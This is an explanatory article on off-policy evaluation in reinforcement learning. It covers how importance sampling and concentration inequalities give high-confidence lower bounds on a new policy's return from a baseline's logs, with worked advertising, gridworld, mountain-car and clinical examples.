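# Off-policy evaluation for safe reinforcement learning: testing a new policy on data from a baseline policy

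## Why would a learner judge a new policy without running it?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one rule for making decisions would perform, using only records that a different rule produced. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. It matters most where trying a bad rule live would cost money or hurt somebody.

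*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) studies one such case, a Fortune 50 company's website that received hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. When a visitor loads a page with an advertising slot, a program reads 31 numbers that summarise what the company knows about that visitor and picks one of two classes of advertisement. Visitors rarely click. The researchers fitted a simulator to real data from the site so that they could check their predictions against the true results. In that simulator, visitors clicked on about 0.38% of the advertisements shown by the program already in use and about 0.43% of those shown by a new program that a learning algorithm had proposed, which is roughly an eighth more clicks. A real company would have to decide whether to switch before seeing the second figure, with only the old program's log to go on, and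 the new program could just as well turn out to be an eighth worse.

### The vocabulary

The 31 numbers are the *state*, which is what the program can observe when it decides. The class of advertisement is the *action*. The *reward* is the number that scores the result, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). For example, a policy might show a certain kind of visitor the first class with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3.

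One visitor's history, with its states, actions and rewards in order, is a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, T. Thomas and his co-authors set T to 20. The total reward over a trajectory is its *return*. Some problems discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay, but on the website γ is 1 and a late click counts as much as an early one. The guarantee that they go on to build requires returns that are never negative, so Thomas and colleagues rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1:

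R = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋),

where R₋ and R₊ are a lower and an upper limit on the total. On the website these are 0 and 20 clicks, so a visitor who clicks once has a return of 0.05.

The *expected return* of a policy, written ρ(π), is the average return it would earn over infinitely many trajectories. For the old program, this is about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, or 0.0038 on the rescaled range. So at least 92 visitors in 100 never click, which is one reason the log gives such weak evidence about small differences between policies.

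The old program is the *baseline policy*: the trusted one, now in use, whose decisions fill the log. The new program is the *candidate policy*. (Many papers write "behavior policy" and "evaluation policy" for these.)

### Learning by trial and learning from records

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner runs a policy, observes the rewards, adjusts the policy and runs it again, occasionally taking a random action to find out what happens. This process involves making mistakes, which are harmless in a simulated game. On a website, however, each mistake shows a real visitor the wrong thing, and in a drug-dosing controller each one is a wrong dose.

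A learner can instead leave the baseline running and judge a candidate policy from the baseline's log. Visitors see no change until someone decides to switch policies, and one log can be used to judge any number of candidates. But the log records only the consequences of the baseline's actions. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), which concerns the Yahoo! news page, describes such data as having a "partial-label" nature, because a click on the displayed article, or its absence, gives no information about the other articles the site could have displayed. A plain average of the logged returns therefore estimates the baseline's expected return, not the candidate's. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to trajectories whose actions the candidate is more likely than the baseline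 to take.

Websites often try a new policy on a small share of their traffic, in what are called bucket tests. Li and colleagues object that these tests take a lot of engineering, may give some users worse service, and are hard to repeat because a live site's metrics change from week to week. A simulator avoids these problems, but somebody has to build it, and its errors carry over into the evaluation. These objections concern cost and convenience, and a company with a cheap, harmless product could reasonably disregard them.

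A hospital can't safely test a new treatment policy by trying it on patients, because a bad policy could kill them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), the dissertation that grew out of this work, uses the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease as its motivating example. Doctors already follow some treatment policy, and an algorithm could use the records of past patients to propose a different one. Thomas argues that the new policy counts as safe to deploy only if there is high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one.

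Medical researchers now make proposals of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* uses physicians' observed choices among 18 possible actions as the baseline for a learned policy. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study in which Kalitmouttou and colleagues trained a model to time the first dose of vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. Using the records of more than 14,000 patients, they projected that mortality would have been lower if the model had guided the timing (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The model did not guide these patients' treatment, so how far a hospital should act on the estimate depends on how well researchers can infer the results of the model's choices from records of the doctors' choices. Doctors, unlike an advertising program,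 don't record the probability with which they chose each action.

### The 2015 definition of a safe algorithm

An estimate on its own doesn't settle whether to switch. If the log suggests 0.43% for the candidate against 0.38% for the baseline, the gap might be luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, made the tolerable amount of bad luck part of the specification. The user picks two numbers. One is a *performance floor*, written ρ₋, the expected return that a new policy must reach, usually the baseline's own. The other is δ, a probability of error that the user can live with, such as 0.05. A learning algorithm is safe if

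Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ.

The algorithm may return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. This leaves the baseline in place and never counts as an error.

Thomas and colleagues attach two conditions to the guarantee. It must hold however the user tunes the algorithm's settings, and the algorithm may assume only that the world is a partially observable Markov decision process. Roughly, this means that what happens next depends on the present state and action, through probabilities that stay the same from one trajectory to the next. They call an algorithm semi-safe if it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that an average of reweighted returns follows a bell curve.

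The probability in the definition comes from the randomness of the log, since the floor, δ and every policy's true expected return are fixed numbers. If 1,000 companies with identical websites each collected their own log and ran the same safe algorithm with δ = 0.05, on average no more than 50 of them would end up with a policy below the floor. That doesn't mean a company that receives a new policy can be 95% confident in it. If the algorithm answered "No Solution Found" to 950 of the companies, the policies it gave the other 50 could all be below the floor and the algorithm would still be safe.

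Thomas gives an extreme version of this, in which the floor is above what even the best possible policy could achieve, and an algorithm returns some policy with probability δ and otherwise declines. The algorithm satisfies the definition of safety, even though every policy it returns is below the floor. An algorithm that always declines is also safe, but useless. So in practice, we also need to know how often a safe algorithm returns a good policy.

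A second limit matters more when patients are involved. The definition concerns expected return, which is an average over trajectories, so it limits the risk of switching to a policy that is worse on average but does not yet address individual disasters. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example from Heger. Leaving out a term common to both, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, and the other earns 310 every time. Both policies meet a minimum average of 310, and a learner that then prefers the higher average will choose the one that occasionally returns only 44. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 44 represents. It could be fewer clicks from one visitor, which is a nuisance, or a patient's death, which a "safe" method was supposed to prevent.

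### What existed before 2015

The estimates came from earlier work. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied importance sampling, a classical technique in statistics, to sequences of decisions. It required a baseline policy that has some chance of taking every action in every state, and it analysed which of its estimators are correct on average and which converge to the true value as the log grows. Neither property is enough to determine how far off an estimate from one finite log might be.

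By 2011, research on off-policy evaluation had advanced further for single decisions. In this setting, called the contextual bandit, a program sees a visitor, picks one item and collects the reward, which ends the interaction. Li and colleagues proposed a simple method. The site chooses among K articles at random for a while. To evaluate a new rule, the researchers keep only the logged visits in which the rule would have picked the article the site displayed, and average the rewards. Each visit is kept with probability 1/K, so T usable visits require about KT logged ones. For a fixed policy, the researchers could state how accurate the average is, with a chosen probability. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combined a model of the rewards with a model of the past policy, and proved that the estimate is accurate if either model is good. Its intended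 uses were health care and internet advertising.

The simple method fails on long sequences. In the website example, suppose the logged choices between two classes of advertisement were random and the candidate policy is deterministic. The chance that one logged choice matches the candidate's is a half, so the chance that all 20 match is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Advertisers often avoided this problem by treating every page view as a separate decision, but the policy most likely to get the next click doesn't necessarily get the most clicks from a visitor over time.

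Thomas and colleagues slightly overstated their case when they wrote that existing methods for sequential problems gave no confidence bounds. Peshkin and Shelton's *Learning from Scarce Experience* had already published a bound on the number of trajectories needed to estimate one policy's value from another's data. In his dissertation, Thomas names two earlier attempts at practical bounds. One, by Mannor and colleagues in 2007, relies on a model of the environment, and its error limits depend on quantities the user doesn't know. The other, Bottou and colleagues' *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), deals with computational advertising and gets better confidence intervals by discarding the few records with enormous weights. Thomas considers this method close to his own and independently developed, but says that its guarantee is only approximate and that it is limited to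 data from a single baseline. Thomas and colleagues therefore seem to have been first only in a narrower sense, with bounds for sequential decisions that are exact under the stated assumptions and tight enough to use.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, from February 2015, takes a candidate policy from any source and computes a lower confidence bound on its expected return. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, from July, adds a method for choosing a candidate that is likely to pass the test, testing it on held-out data, and repeating the cycle. The dissertation, from September, combines the two, adds better estimators and proofs, and sets out the definition of a safe algorithm, along with the warnings above. It also renames the July method "safe policy improvement", because Thomas had come to think the old name was misleading, since the method doesn't guarantee an improvement.

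### What else "safe" can mean

Most research on safe reinforcement learning is quite different from off-policy evaluation. García and Fernández sort the field into two families in their survey.

Methods in the first family change the objective, so the learner no longer simply maximises expected return. Some maximise the worst-case return, which in Heger's example means taking the steady 310. Others subtract a penalty for risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of entering an error state. A third group maximises expected return subject to constraints, such as keeping another expected quantity below a limit. This group has grown a great deal, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) repeats the older classification and then concentrates on constrained problems.

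The second family of methods keeps the objective the same and changes exploration, in which the learner tries actions to see what they do. A teacher may provide examples before learning starts, or demonstrations from which the learner derives a whole policy. Researchers did the latter for helicopter control, where a bad experiment can cause a crash. A teacher may also give advice during learning, or the learner may use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

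Outside both families, control engineers have long been able to guarantee that a system stays stable or avoids forbidden states. Thomas observes that their methods typically require much advance knowledge of how the system responds to each action. An engineer may know this about a motor but is unlikely to know it about the people who visit a website.

The 2015 approach doesn't fit neatly into either of García and Fernández's families, because it keeps the ordinary objective and applies its safeguard at deployment. It can also be combined with methods from either family, because the lower bound doesn't depend on which algorithm produced the candidate policy. For example, a user can apply the same test, on the baseline's records, to a policy from a risk-averse method, provided that the user still wants to protect its expected return.

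## How can the baseline's records predict another policy's return?

Importance sampling multiplies each return in the log by the trajectory's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the baseline. Both probabilities depend partly on the unknown probabilities of how visitors or patients respond, but these cancel in the ratio.

### Why the unknown probabilities cancel

Write π_b for the baseline and π_c for the candidate. A trajectory τ starts in some state s₁, with a probability d(s₁) that depends on who happens to visit. The policy picks an action a₁ with probability π(a₁|s₁). A reward r₁ and a new state s₂ follow, with a probability P(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) that depends on how the visitor reacts. The policy then acts again, and so on until step T. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of all these:

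Pr(τ|π) = d(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(r₂, s₃|s₂, a₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T) × P(r_T|s_T, a_T).

The factors d and P describe the visitors, so they are the same whichever policy is running. Dividing the candidate's version of this product by the baseline's version removes them and leaves the importance weight:

w(τ) = Pr(τ|π_c) / Pr(τ|π_b) = [π_c(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_c(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

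Everything on the right is an action probability from one of two known programs, so the analyst needs no model of the visitors.

Thomas proves that the same cancellation works when the policy sees only part of the true state, since the probabilities that govern the hidden part also appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Jiang and Xie (2025) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that importance sampling ignores state and treats the data as a branching tree of trajectories. This makes the method robust, but it wastes data because it doesn't pool the evidence from two trajectories that pass through the same state.

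### Why the average comes out right

A trajectory's importance-weighted return is w(τ)R(τ). To find its average under the baseline, multiply each trajectory's value by the baseline's probability of producing it, and add up:

Σ Pr(τ|π_b) × [Pr(τ|π_c) / Pr(τ|π_b)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|π_c) × R(τ) = ρ(π_c).

The baseline's probability cancels, leaving the definition of the candidate's expected return. So the analyst computes w(τ)R(τ) for each of the n logged trajectories and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over all the logs the baseline might have produced. If every return is set to 1, the same derivation shows that the expected weight is 1.

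In a two-step example, the baseline picks A or B with probability 0.5 each at every step, the candidate picks B with probability 0.9, and each B earns half a point. The candidate's expected return is therefore 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Each B in the log multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each A multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Trajectory | Baseline's probability | Weight | Return | Importance-weighted return |
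|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 3.24 | 1 | 3.24 |

The last column averages 0.9, as it should, although no single entry is close to 0.9.

### A cautious candidate and a bold one

In a longer example, the baseline makes 20 such choices, and each B earns a twentieth of a point. A cautious candidate picks B with probability 0.6 and a bold one with probability 0.9, so their expected returns are 0.6 and 0.9. For the cautious candidate, each B multiplies the weight by 1.2 and each A multiplies it by 0.8.

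| Trajectory | Weight for the cautious candidate | Weight for the bold candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Bs and 10 As | 0.66 | 0.00004 |
| 14 Bs and 6 As | 3.37 | 0.24 |
| 20 Bs | 38 | 127,000 |

In the middle row, 14 Bs is more than the baseline usually produces but fewer than the bold candidate's typical 18. Exactly 14 Bs occur in only 0.9% of the bold candidate's trajectories, against 3.7% of the baseline's, so the log contains too many of these trajectories and the weight is below 1. The weight for a run of 20 Bs is enormous because such a run occurs in 12% of the bold candidate's trajectories but only about one in a million of the baseline's.

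A log of 1,000 trajectories gives a fairly good estimate for the cautious candidate, with a standard error of about 0.03 around a true value of 0.6. The same log is nearly useless for the bold candidate. About four in five such logs contain no trajectory with 18 or more Bs, and these almost always give an estimate well below 0.9. The rest contain at least one such trajectory and give an estimate above 1, even though the return can't exceed 1. The estimate is unbiased for both candidates, but its variance is much larger for the bold one and can grow exponentially with the horizon.

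Thomas found the same lopsidedness in a gridworld, a toy problem in which a program moves one square at a time towards a goal, for at most 100 steps. He used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random to evaluate a much better policy. The average importance-weighted return was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. But the largest individual value was 68.3 and about 70% were close to zero, so an estimate from a single trajectory would have been too low at least 70% of the time.

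### Actions that the baseline never takes

The derivation divides by the baseline's probability of each trajectory, so it covers only trajectories that the baseline can produce. The estimate is unbiased if, in each state, the baseline has some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take there. This support condition is weaker than the requirement of Precup and colleagues, which also covered actions that the candidate never takes.

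A violation causes no visible error in the arithmetic. As Thomas and colleagues point out, division by zero never occurs, because the log never contains an action to which the baseline gives zero probability. Suppose that a candidate in the 20-step example picks a third action, C, one time in ten, and that the baseline never picks C. Only 12% of the candidate's trajectories avoid C, and the estimate covers only those. If every trajectory had a return of 0.5, the candidate's true expected return would be 0.5, but the estimate would average about 0.06.

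In the appendix to *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues prove that this error can't make the estimate too high on average. The candidate's expected return is a sum over its possible trajectories, in which each trajectory contributes its probability under the candidate times its return. The average importance-weighted return is the same sum, but only over the trajectories that the baseline can also produce. Probabilities and returns are never negative, so leaving out the other trajectories can't raise the total. Any number below the estimate's average is therefore also below the candidate's true expected return, so a lower confidence bound built from these estimates remains valid even when the support condition fails.

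The proof requires returns of at least 0, and this matters in practice. If a hospital scores a survival as 0 and a death as −1, a candidate that always gives a drug no doctor in the log has given gets the best possible estimate, 0, because every weight is zero. If the hospital scores the same outcomes as 1 for a survival and 0 for a death, the estimate is still 0, but that is now the worst possible score. Rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 therefore makes missing data about a candidate's actions count against it.

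The proof concerns the estimate's average, so a single lucky log can still give too high a figure. A candidate also gets no credit for good actions that the baseline never takes. This matters in practice because many systems choose actions without any randomness. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* assumed a log with some variety in it, but a program that always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward produces none. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that such a log has no information about the rewards of the other actions. Its remedy is to compare people just either side of the boundary where the program switches actions, since they are much alike but received different treatment. A simpler remedy is to mix in a small amount of uniformly random choice, which Jiang and Xie report operators often do in single-decision applications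 to keep the data usable.

Meeting the support condition doesn't ensure an accurate estimate, because the condition requires only a probability above zero. In another of Thomas's gridworld tests, the candidate produced one trajectory about half the time, while the baseline's probability of producing it was roughly 10⁻⁴⁷. That trajectory accounted for more than half of the candidate's expected return of 0.97. It never appeared in the log, so the estimate stayed far too low, with occasional jumps when some other rare trajectory appeared.

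### Weighting each reward separately

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by all T ratios. This is more than it needs to do, because a visitor's click on the third advertisement can't depend on which advertisement the program shows at step 20. Precup and colleagues therefore proposed per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. Before any rescaling, a trajectory's contribution becomes

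w₁r₁ + γw₂r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹w_T r_T,

where w_t is the product of the first t ratios. The estimate is still unbiased. Whatever has happened so far, the ratios for the remaining steps average 1, so leaving them out doesn't change the average.

It usually removes some noise. In the two-step example, the trajectory B, A now contributes 0.9 instead of 0.18, and B, B contributes 2.52 instead of 3.24. The average is still 0.9, but the variance falls from 1.83 to 0.99.

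Per-decision weighting doesn't always reduce variance, though. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) presents two-step problems small enough for exact calculation. Per-decision weighting reduced the variance from 0.54 to 0.45 in one problem but raised it from 0.12 to 0.24 in another. Dropping the later ratios never increases the variance of any single reward's term, but the variance of a sum also depends on how its terms vary together. If the largest weights fall on trajectories with small returns, the weights and returns partly offset each other, and weighting the rewards separately can lose that benefit.

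Negative rewards cause a different problem. When Thomas applied per-decision weighting to the same 500,000 gridworld trajectories, the individual values ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6, compared with 0 to 68 without it. But most steps in the gridworld cost a point, and a large weight on a negative reward could push a single value down to about −10⁵⁸. The bounds that Thomas wanted work badly when the lowest possible value is far from the truth, so he couldn't use this estimator for them. He therefore subtracted the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting, and added the total back afterwards. This kept the values from going below 0, and he could extend the proof about the direction of the error to this version. However, the largest value rose back to 60.5. Most of the apparent gain in this test therefore came from where zero lay on the reward scale, and rather little came from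 dropping the later ratios.

The shifted version does better when rewards arrive throughout a trajectory instead of mostly at the end. In a gridworld test with rewards throughout, the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling was on average 15 times that of the shifted version.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted importance sampling changes the denominator. Instead of dividing the total of the importance-weighted returns by the number of trajectories, it divides by the sum of the weights:

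(w₁R₁ + … + w_nR_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n),

where the subscripts now number the trajectories. The result is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. A huge weight appears both above and below the line and can't send the estimate to 60,000.

The bold candidate's expected return in the 20-step example is 0.9. With a log of only two trajectories, one with 14 Bs and one with 10, ordinary importance sampling estimates it at 0.08. Weighted importance sampling gives 0.70, because nearly all the weight falls on the first trajectory, whose return is 0.7.

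This estimator is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which on average is the baseline's expected return rather than the candidate's. As the log grows, the average weight approaches 1, the two denominators become nearly equal and the bias disappears. The estimator is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the candidate's true expected return as data accumulates, provided that the support condition holds. If every weight in the log is zero, the formula is undefined and the analyst has to choose a fallback value. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses 1/2, the middle of the range.

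Weighted importance sampling is often more accurate than ordinary importance sampling. Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states each, using up to 1,000 trajectories. The ordinary estimator converged slowly and erratically, and the weighted one did much better. They also tried combining weighted and per-decision sampling, which did surprisingly poorly. Thomas later found a flaw that probably explains this result. The combined estimator's denominator sums the weights over all steps and trajectories, so even when the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, the estimate converges to the expected return divided by the number of steps. His corrected version divides separately at each step by the sum, across trajectories, of the weights up to that step, and it is consistent. In his gridworld tests, the weighted estimators typically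 had errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary importance sampling.

However, weighted importance sampling can overestimate the candidate's return when the support condition fails, which is a serious drawback for a safety test. Thomas gives a minimal example with two outcomes, worth 0 and 1. The candidate produces each half the time, so its expected return is 0.5. The baseline always produces the outcome worth 1, so the weighted average is 1 however much data there is. Ordinary importance sampling gives each logged outcome a weight of 0.5 and correctly estimates the return as 0.5.

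Weighted sampling's failures are also harder to notice. In the gridworld test with the 10⁻⁴⁷ trajectory, the weighted estimates began near the baseline's expected return of 0.90, and after four million trajectories they had moved little towards the candidate's 0.97. An estimate of 0.90 looks plausible, so an analyst could easily conclude that the two policies were equally good. The ordinary estimate in the same test was so low that anyone would have suspected an error.

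### What the log must contain

For every decision, the log must record the state as the baseline received it, the action, the reward, and the probability with which the baseline chose that action. The log can omit the candidate's probabilities, because the analyst can compute them later by running the candidate on the logged states. The analyst could recover the baseline's probabilities the same way, but only if somebody kept the exact version of the program that was running at the time. Thomas and colleagues label each trajectory with the policy that generated it, which also lets them combine trajectories from several earlier policies by using each policy's own probabilities in the denominators.

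How these probabilities are chosen affects the accuracy of every later estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains how a recommendation platform can choose them in advance to minimise the expected squared error, while considering the quality of the recommendations users receive in the meantime.

The trajectories also have to be complete, because the ordinary importance weight includes the last action and the return includes the last reward. If the website stopped recording after ten of the 20 advertisements, an analyst could estimate clicks on the first ten but not the total. Selective gaps are worse. If a hospital deletes the records of patients who transferred elsewhere, the remaining trajectories are no longer a fair sample of what the baseline does, and weighting by action probabilities can't correct that. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds two requirements.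 The definition of the outcome must stay the same throughout, and the record must include everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. A doctor violates the second requirement by treating a patient more gently because the patient looks frail and not recording the frailty.

Researchers also use the estimators on medical records, which lack the doctors' action probabilities. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), for example, applies weighted and weighted per-decision sampling to treatment policies for intensive care. Researchers must first estimate the missing probabilities, and any error in that estimate affects the weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem for programs built on language models. It replaces the baseline's unknown trajectory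 probabilities with a generative model trained on the log. This method recovers the candidate's true distribution of trajectories exactly only if the model reproduces the baseline's distribution.

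## How does the estimate become a guarantee?

A concentration inequality turns the average of a sample into a lower confidence bound by subtracting a margin for luck. Here the sample is the importance-weighted returns X₁, …, X_n of the n logged trajectories, and their true mean, μ, is the candidate's expected return. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs that the baseline might have produced,

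μ ≥ mean(X) − margin,

where the margin shrinks as n grows and widens as δ gets smaller.

The probability comes from the randomness of the log, as in the definition of a safe algorithm. Thomas therefore warns against reading a 95% bound of 0.8 as a 95% chance that the new policy's expected return is at least 0.8.

### Three older inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality from 1963, which the 2015 papers call Chernoff-Hoeffding, uses only the sample mean and the largest value, b, that any X could take:

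μ ≥ mean(X) − b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Ordinary returns can't exceed 1, so with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.04. Importance-weighted returns can be much larger than 1, and the margin grows in proportion to their largest possible value. In the earlier 20-step example, the cautious candidate has an expected return of 0.6, but its importance-weighted return can be as large as 38, so its margin is about 1.5. The resulting lower bound of −0.9 is worthless because every return is at least 0. For the bold candidate, the largest possible value is about 127,000 and the margin is about 4,900. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take more than two trillion trajectories.

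Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived a bound that also uses the sample variance, V:

μ ≥ mean(X) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Maurer and Pontil's proof starts from Bennett's inequality, which has a similar first term but uses the true variance, plus a small term, b ln(1/δ)/(3n). The true variance is unknown, so they also prove that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the sample standard deviation by more than b√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Either bound can fail, so they allow each a failure probability of δ/2, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). Substituting the second bound into the first adds roughly 2b ln(2/δ)/n to Bennett's small term, and the coefficients 2 and 1/3 add up to the 7/3 in the formula.

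The range b is now divided by n instead of √n. For the cautious candidate, 1,000 trajectories typically give 0.60 − 0.07 − 0.33 = 0.20, which is at least above zero. For the bold candidate, the last term alone is about 1,100.

These margins are so wide because both inequalities allow for rare, huge weights, even when the log contains none. For example, one trajectory with a weight of 127,000 among 1,000 would push the average above 100 and could make the lower bound too high. A log without these rare values has an average that is too low, which can't make a lower bound wrong. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same point in general terms. When rewards are positive, importance-weighted estimates have light lower tails and heavy upper ones, so the paper advises against ever using two-sided inequalities for them.

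Anderson's inequality, from 1969, uses the whole sample and doesn't involve b. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) explain in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* that it puts a band around the observed distribution that contains the true one with high probability, then finds the most extreme mean that any distribution inside the band could have. For a lower bound on values that can't be negative, this amounts to setting the largest values in the sample to zero and taking the average. The fraction set to zero is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 4.3% of 1,000 trajectories. The cautious candidate's bound is then typically 0.45. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) prove in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* that Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's at the error probabilities people use in practice.

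Thomas and colleagues point out that Anderson's bound tends to be looser than Maurer and Pontil's when the values have no long tail. They add that it requires every value to come from the same distribution, so it can't be used when the log combines trajectories from several baselines.

### Cutting the large values

Theorem 1 of *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* keeps Maurer and Pontil's formula but removes b from it. The user first fixes a threshold, c, and replaces every value above c with c itself, so that Y_i = min(X_i, c). This never raises a value, so the true mean of the Ys is at most μ. The Ys also can't exceed c, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality applies to them with c in place of b. It gives a number that is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below the true mean of the Ys and therefore also below μ:

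μ ≥ mean(Y) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n),

where V is now the sample variance of the cut values.

The full theorem allows a separate threshold c_i for each trajectory, which can help when the log comes from several baselines with very different weights. The proof divides each Y_i by its c_i so that every value lies between 0 and 1, applies the inequality, and converts back to the original scale. Thomas and colleagues used one threshold for all trajectories in their experiments. In his dissertation, Thomas calls the theorem the collapsed upper tail inequality.

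The method works because cutting makes the estimate too low, which is harmless for a lower bound. The same procedure therefore can't produce an upper bound. To get one, Thomas flips the returns before weighting them, so that a return of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and computes a lower bound on the flipped quantity.

For example, suppose c = 10, the cut values have a mean of 0.60 and a sample variance of 1, and δ = 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is 3.69.

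| Trajectories | Mean of cut values | Range term | Variance term | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.428 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.564 |

If the performance floor is 0.55, the candidate passes only with the larger log, although both logs give the same estimate. About 5,900 trajectories would be enough for it to pass.

Thomas and colleagues also rearrange the formula to give the confidence that the expected return reaches a chosen floor. In this example, the confidence for a floor of 0.55 is 99.6% with 10,000 trajectories and zero with 1,000. The smaller sample is too small for the inequality to guarantee anything useful about that floor, so a confidence of zero doesn't mean that the candidate is bad.

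### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold widens the margin, and a low one discards too much of the mean. For the cautious candidate, a typical log of 1,000 trajectories gives these results:

| Threshold c | Mean of cut values | Range term | Variance term | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
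| 38 (no cutting) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Cutting at 4 more than doubles the bound and lowers the mean by only 0.02, because few trajectories have values above 4. For the bold candidate, even the best threshold gives a bound below 0.01. This is far below the true expected return of 0.9 because most of that return comes from trajectories that the log probably doesn't contain.

The user has to choose the threshold c without looking at the data used to compute the bound. If they tried 100 thresholds on the same log and kept the highest bound, that bound would be high partly by luck. The proof would also fail, because computing the threshold from the sample makes the cut values depend on one another.

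Thomas and colleagues therefore split the log at random, using a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. For each possible c, they predict the bound by putting the mean and variance of the cut values in the small part into the formula, with the number of trajectories in the large part as n. They pick the c, no smaller than 1, that gives the highest predicted bound. If the small part is unrepresentative, c will be a poor choice and the bound will be looser than necessary, but it will still be valid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also requires the threshold to be fixed independently, and calls the resulting bound "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error".

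Thomas and colleagues chose a twentieth of the data only because it worked well in preliminary experiments, and they call their scheme ad hoc. The dissertation uses a fifth instead, on the grounds that this is enough to find a good threshold and wastes at most 20% of the data.

Bottou and colleagues' earlier method sets to zero any importance weight above the fifth-largest in the log. Its guarantee is only approximate because it takes this threshold from the same data as the bound. In Thomas's gridworld experiments, its bounds were always looser than those from Theorem 1, even though an approximate method should have the advantage. Thomas suspects the way the method chooses its threshold, but says the cause could also be that it discards large values instead of reducing them to the threshold.

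### The mountain-car test

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must reverse up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. Thomas and colleagues used a simplified version with a horizon of 20. Their baseline was mediocre, and they obtained the candidate by moving the baseline's settings in a direction that should improve it. From 100,000 baseline trajectories, the average importance-weighted return was 0.191. The largest single value was about 316, but the largest possible value was more than a billion. (The paper gives it as about 10^9.4, whereas two of the bounds below imply roughly 1.5 × 10⁹.)

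| Inequality | 95% lower confidence bound |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer-Pontil | −129,703 |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best threshold was around 100, where the range term is about 0.009. Without a threshold, that term accounts for essentially all of the −129,703 lower bound from Maurer and Pontil's inequality.

With 100,000 trajectories, Anderson's inequality set the largest 0.43% of the values to zero, which lowered the average from 0.191 to 0.055. So about 430 trajectories supplied roughly 70% of the estimate. Theorem 1 gives a tighter bound because it keeps these trajectories and limits how much each can count.

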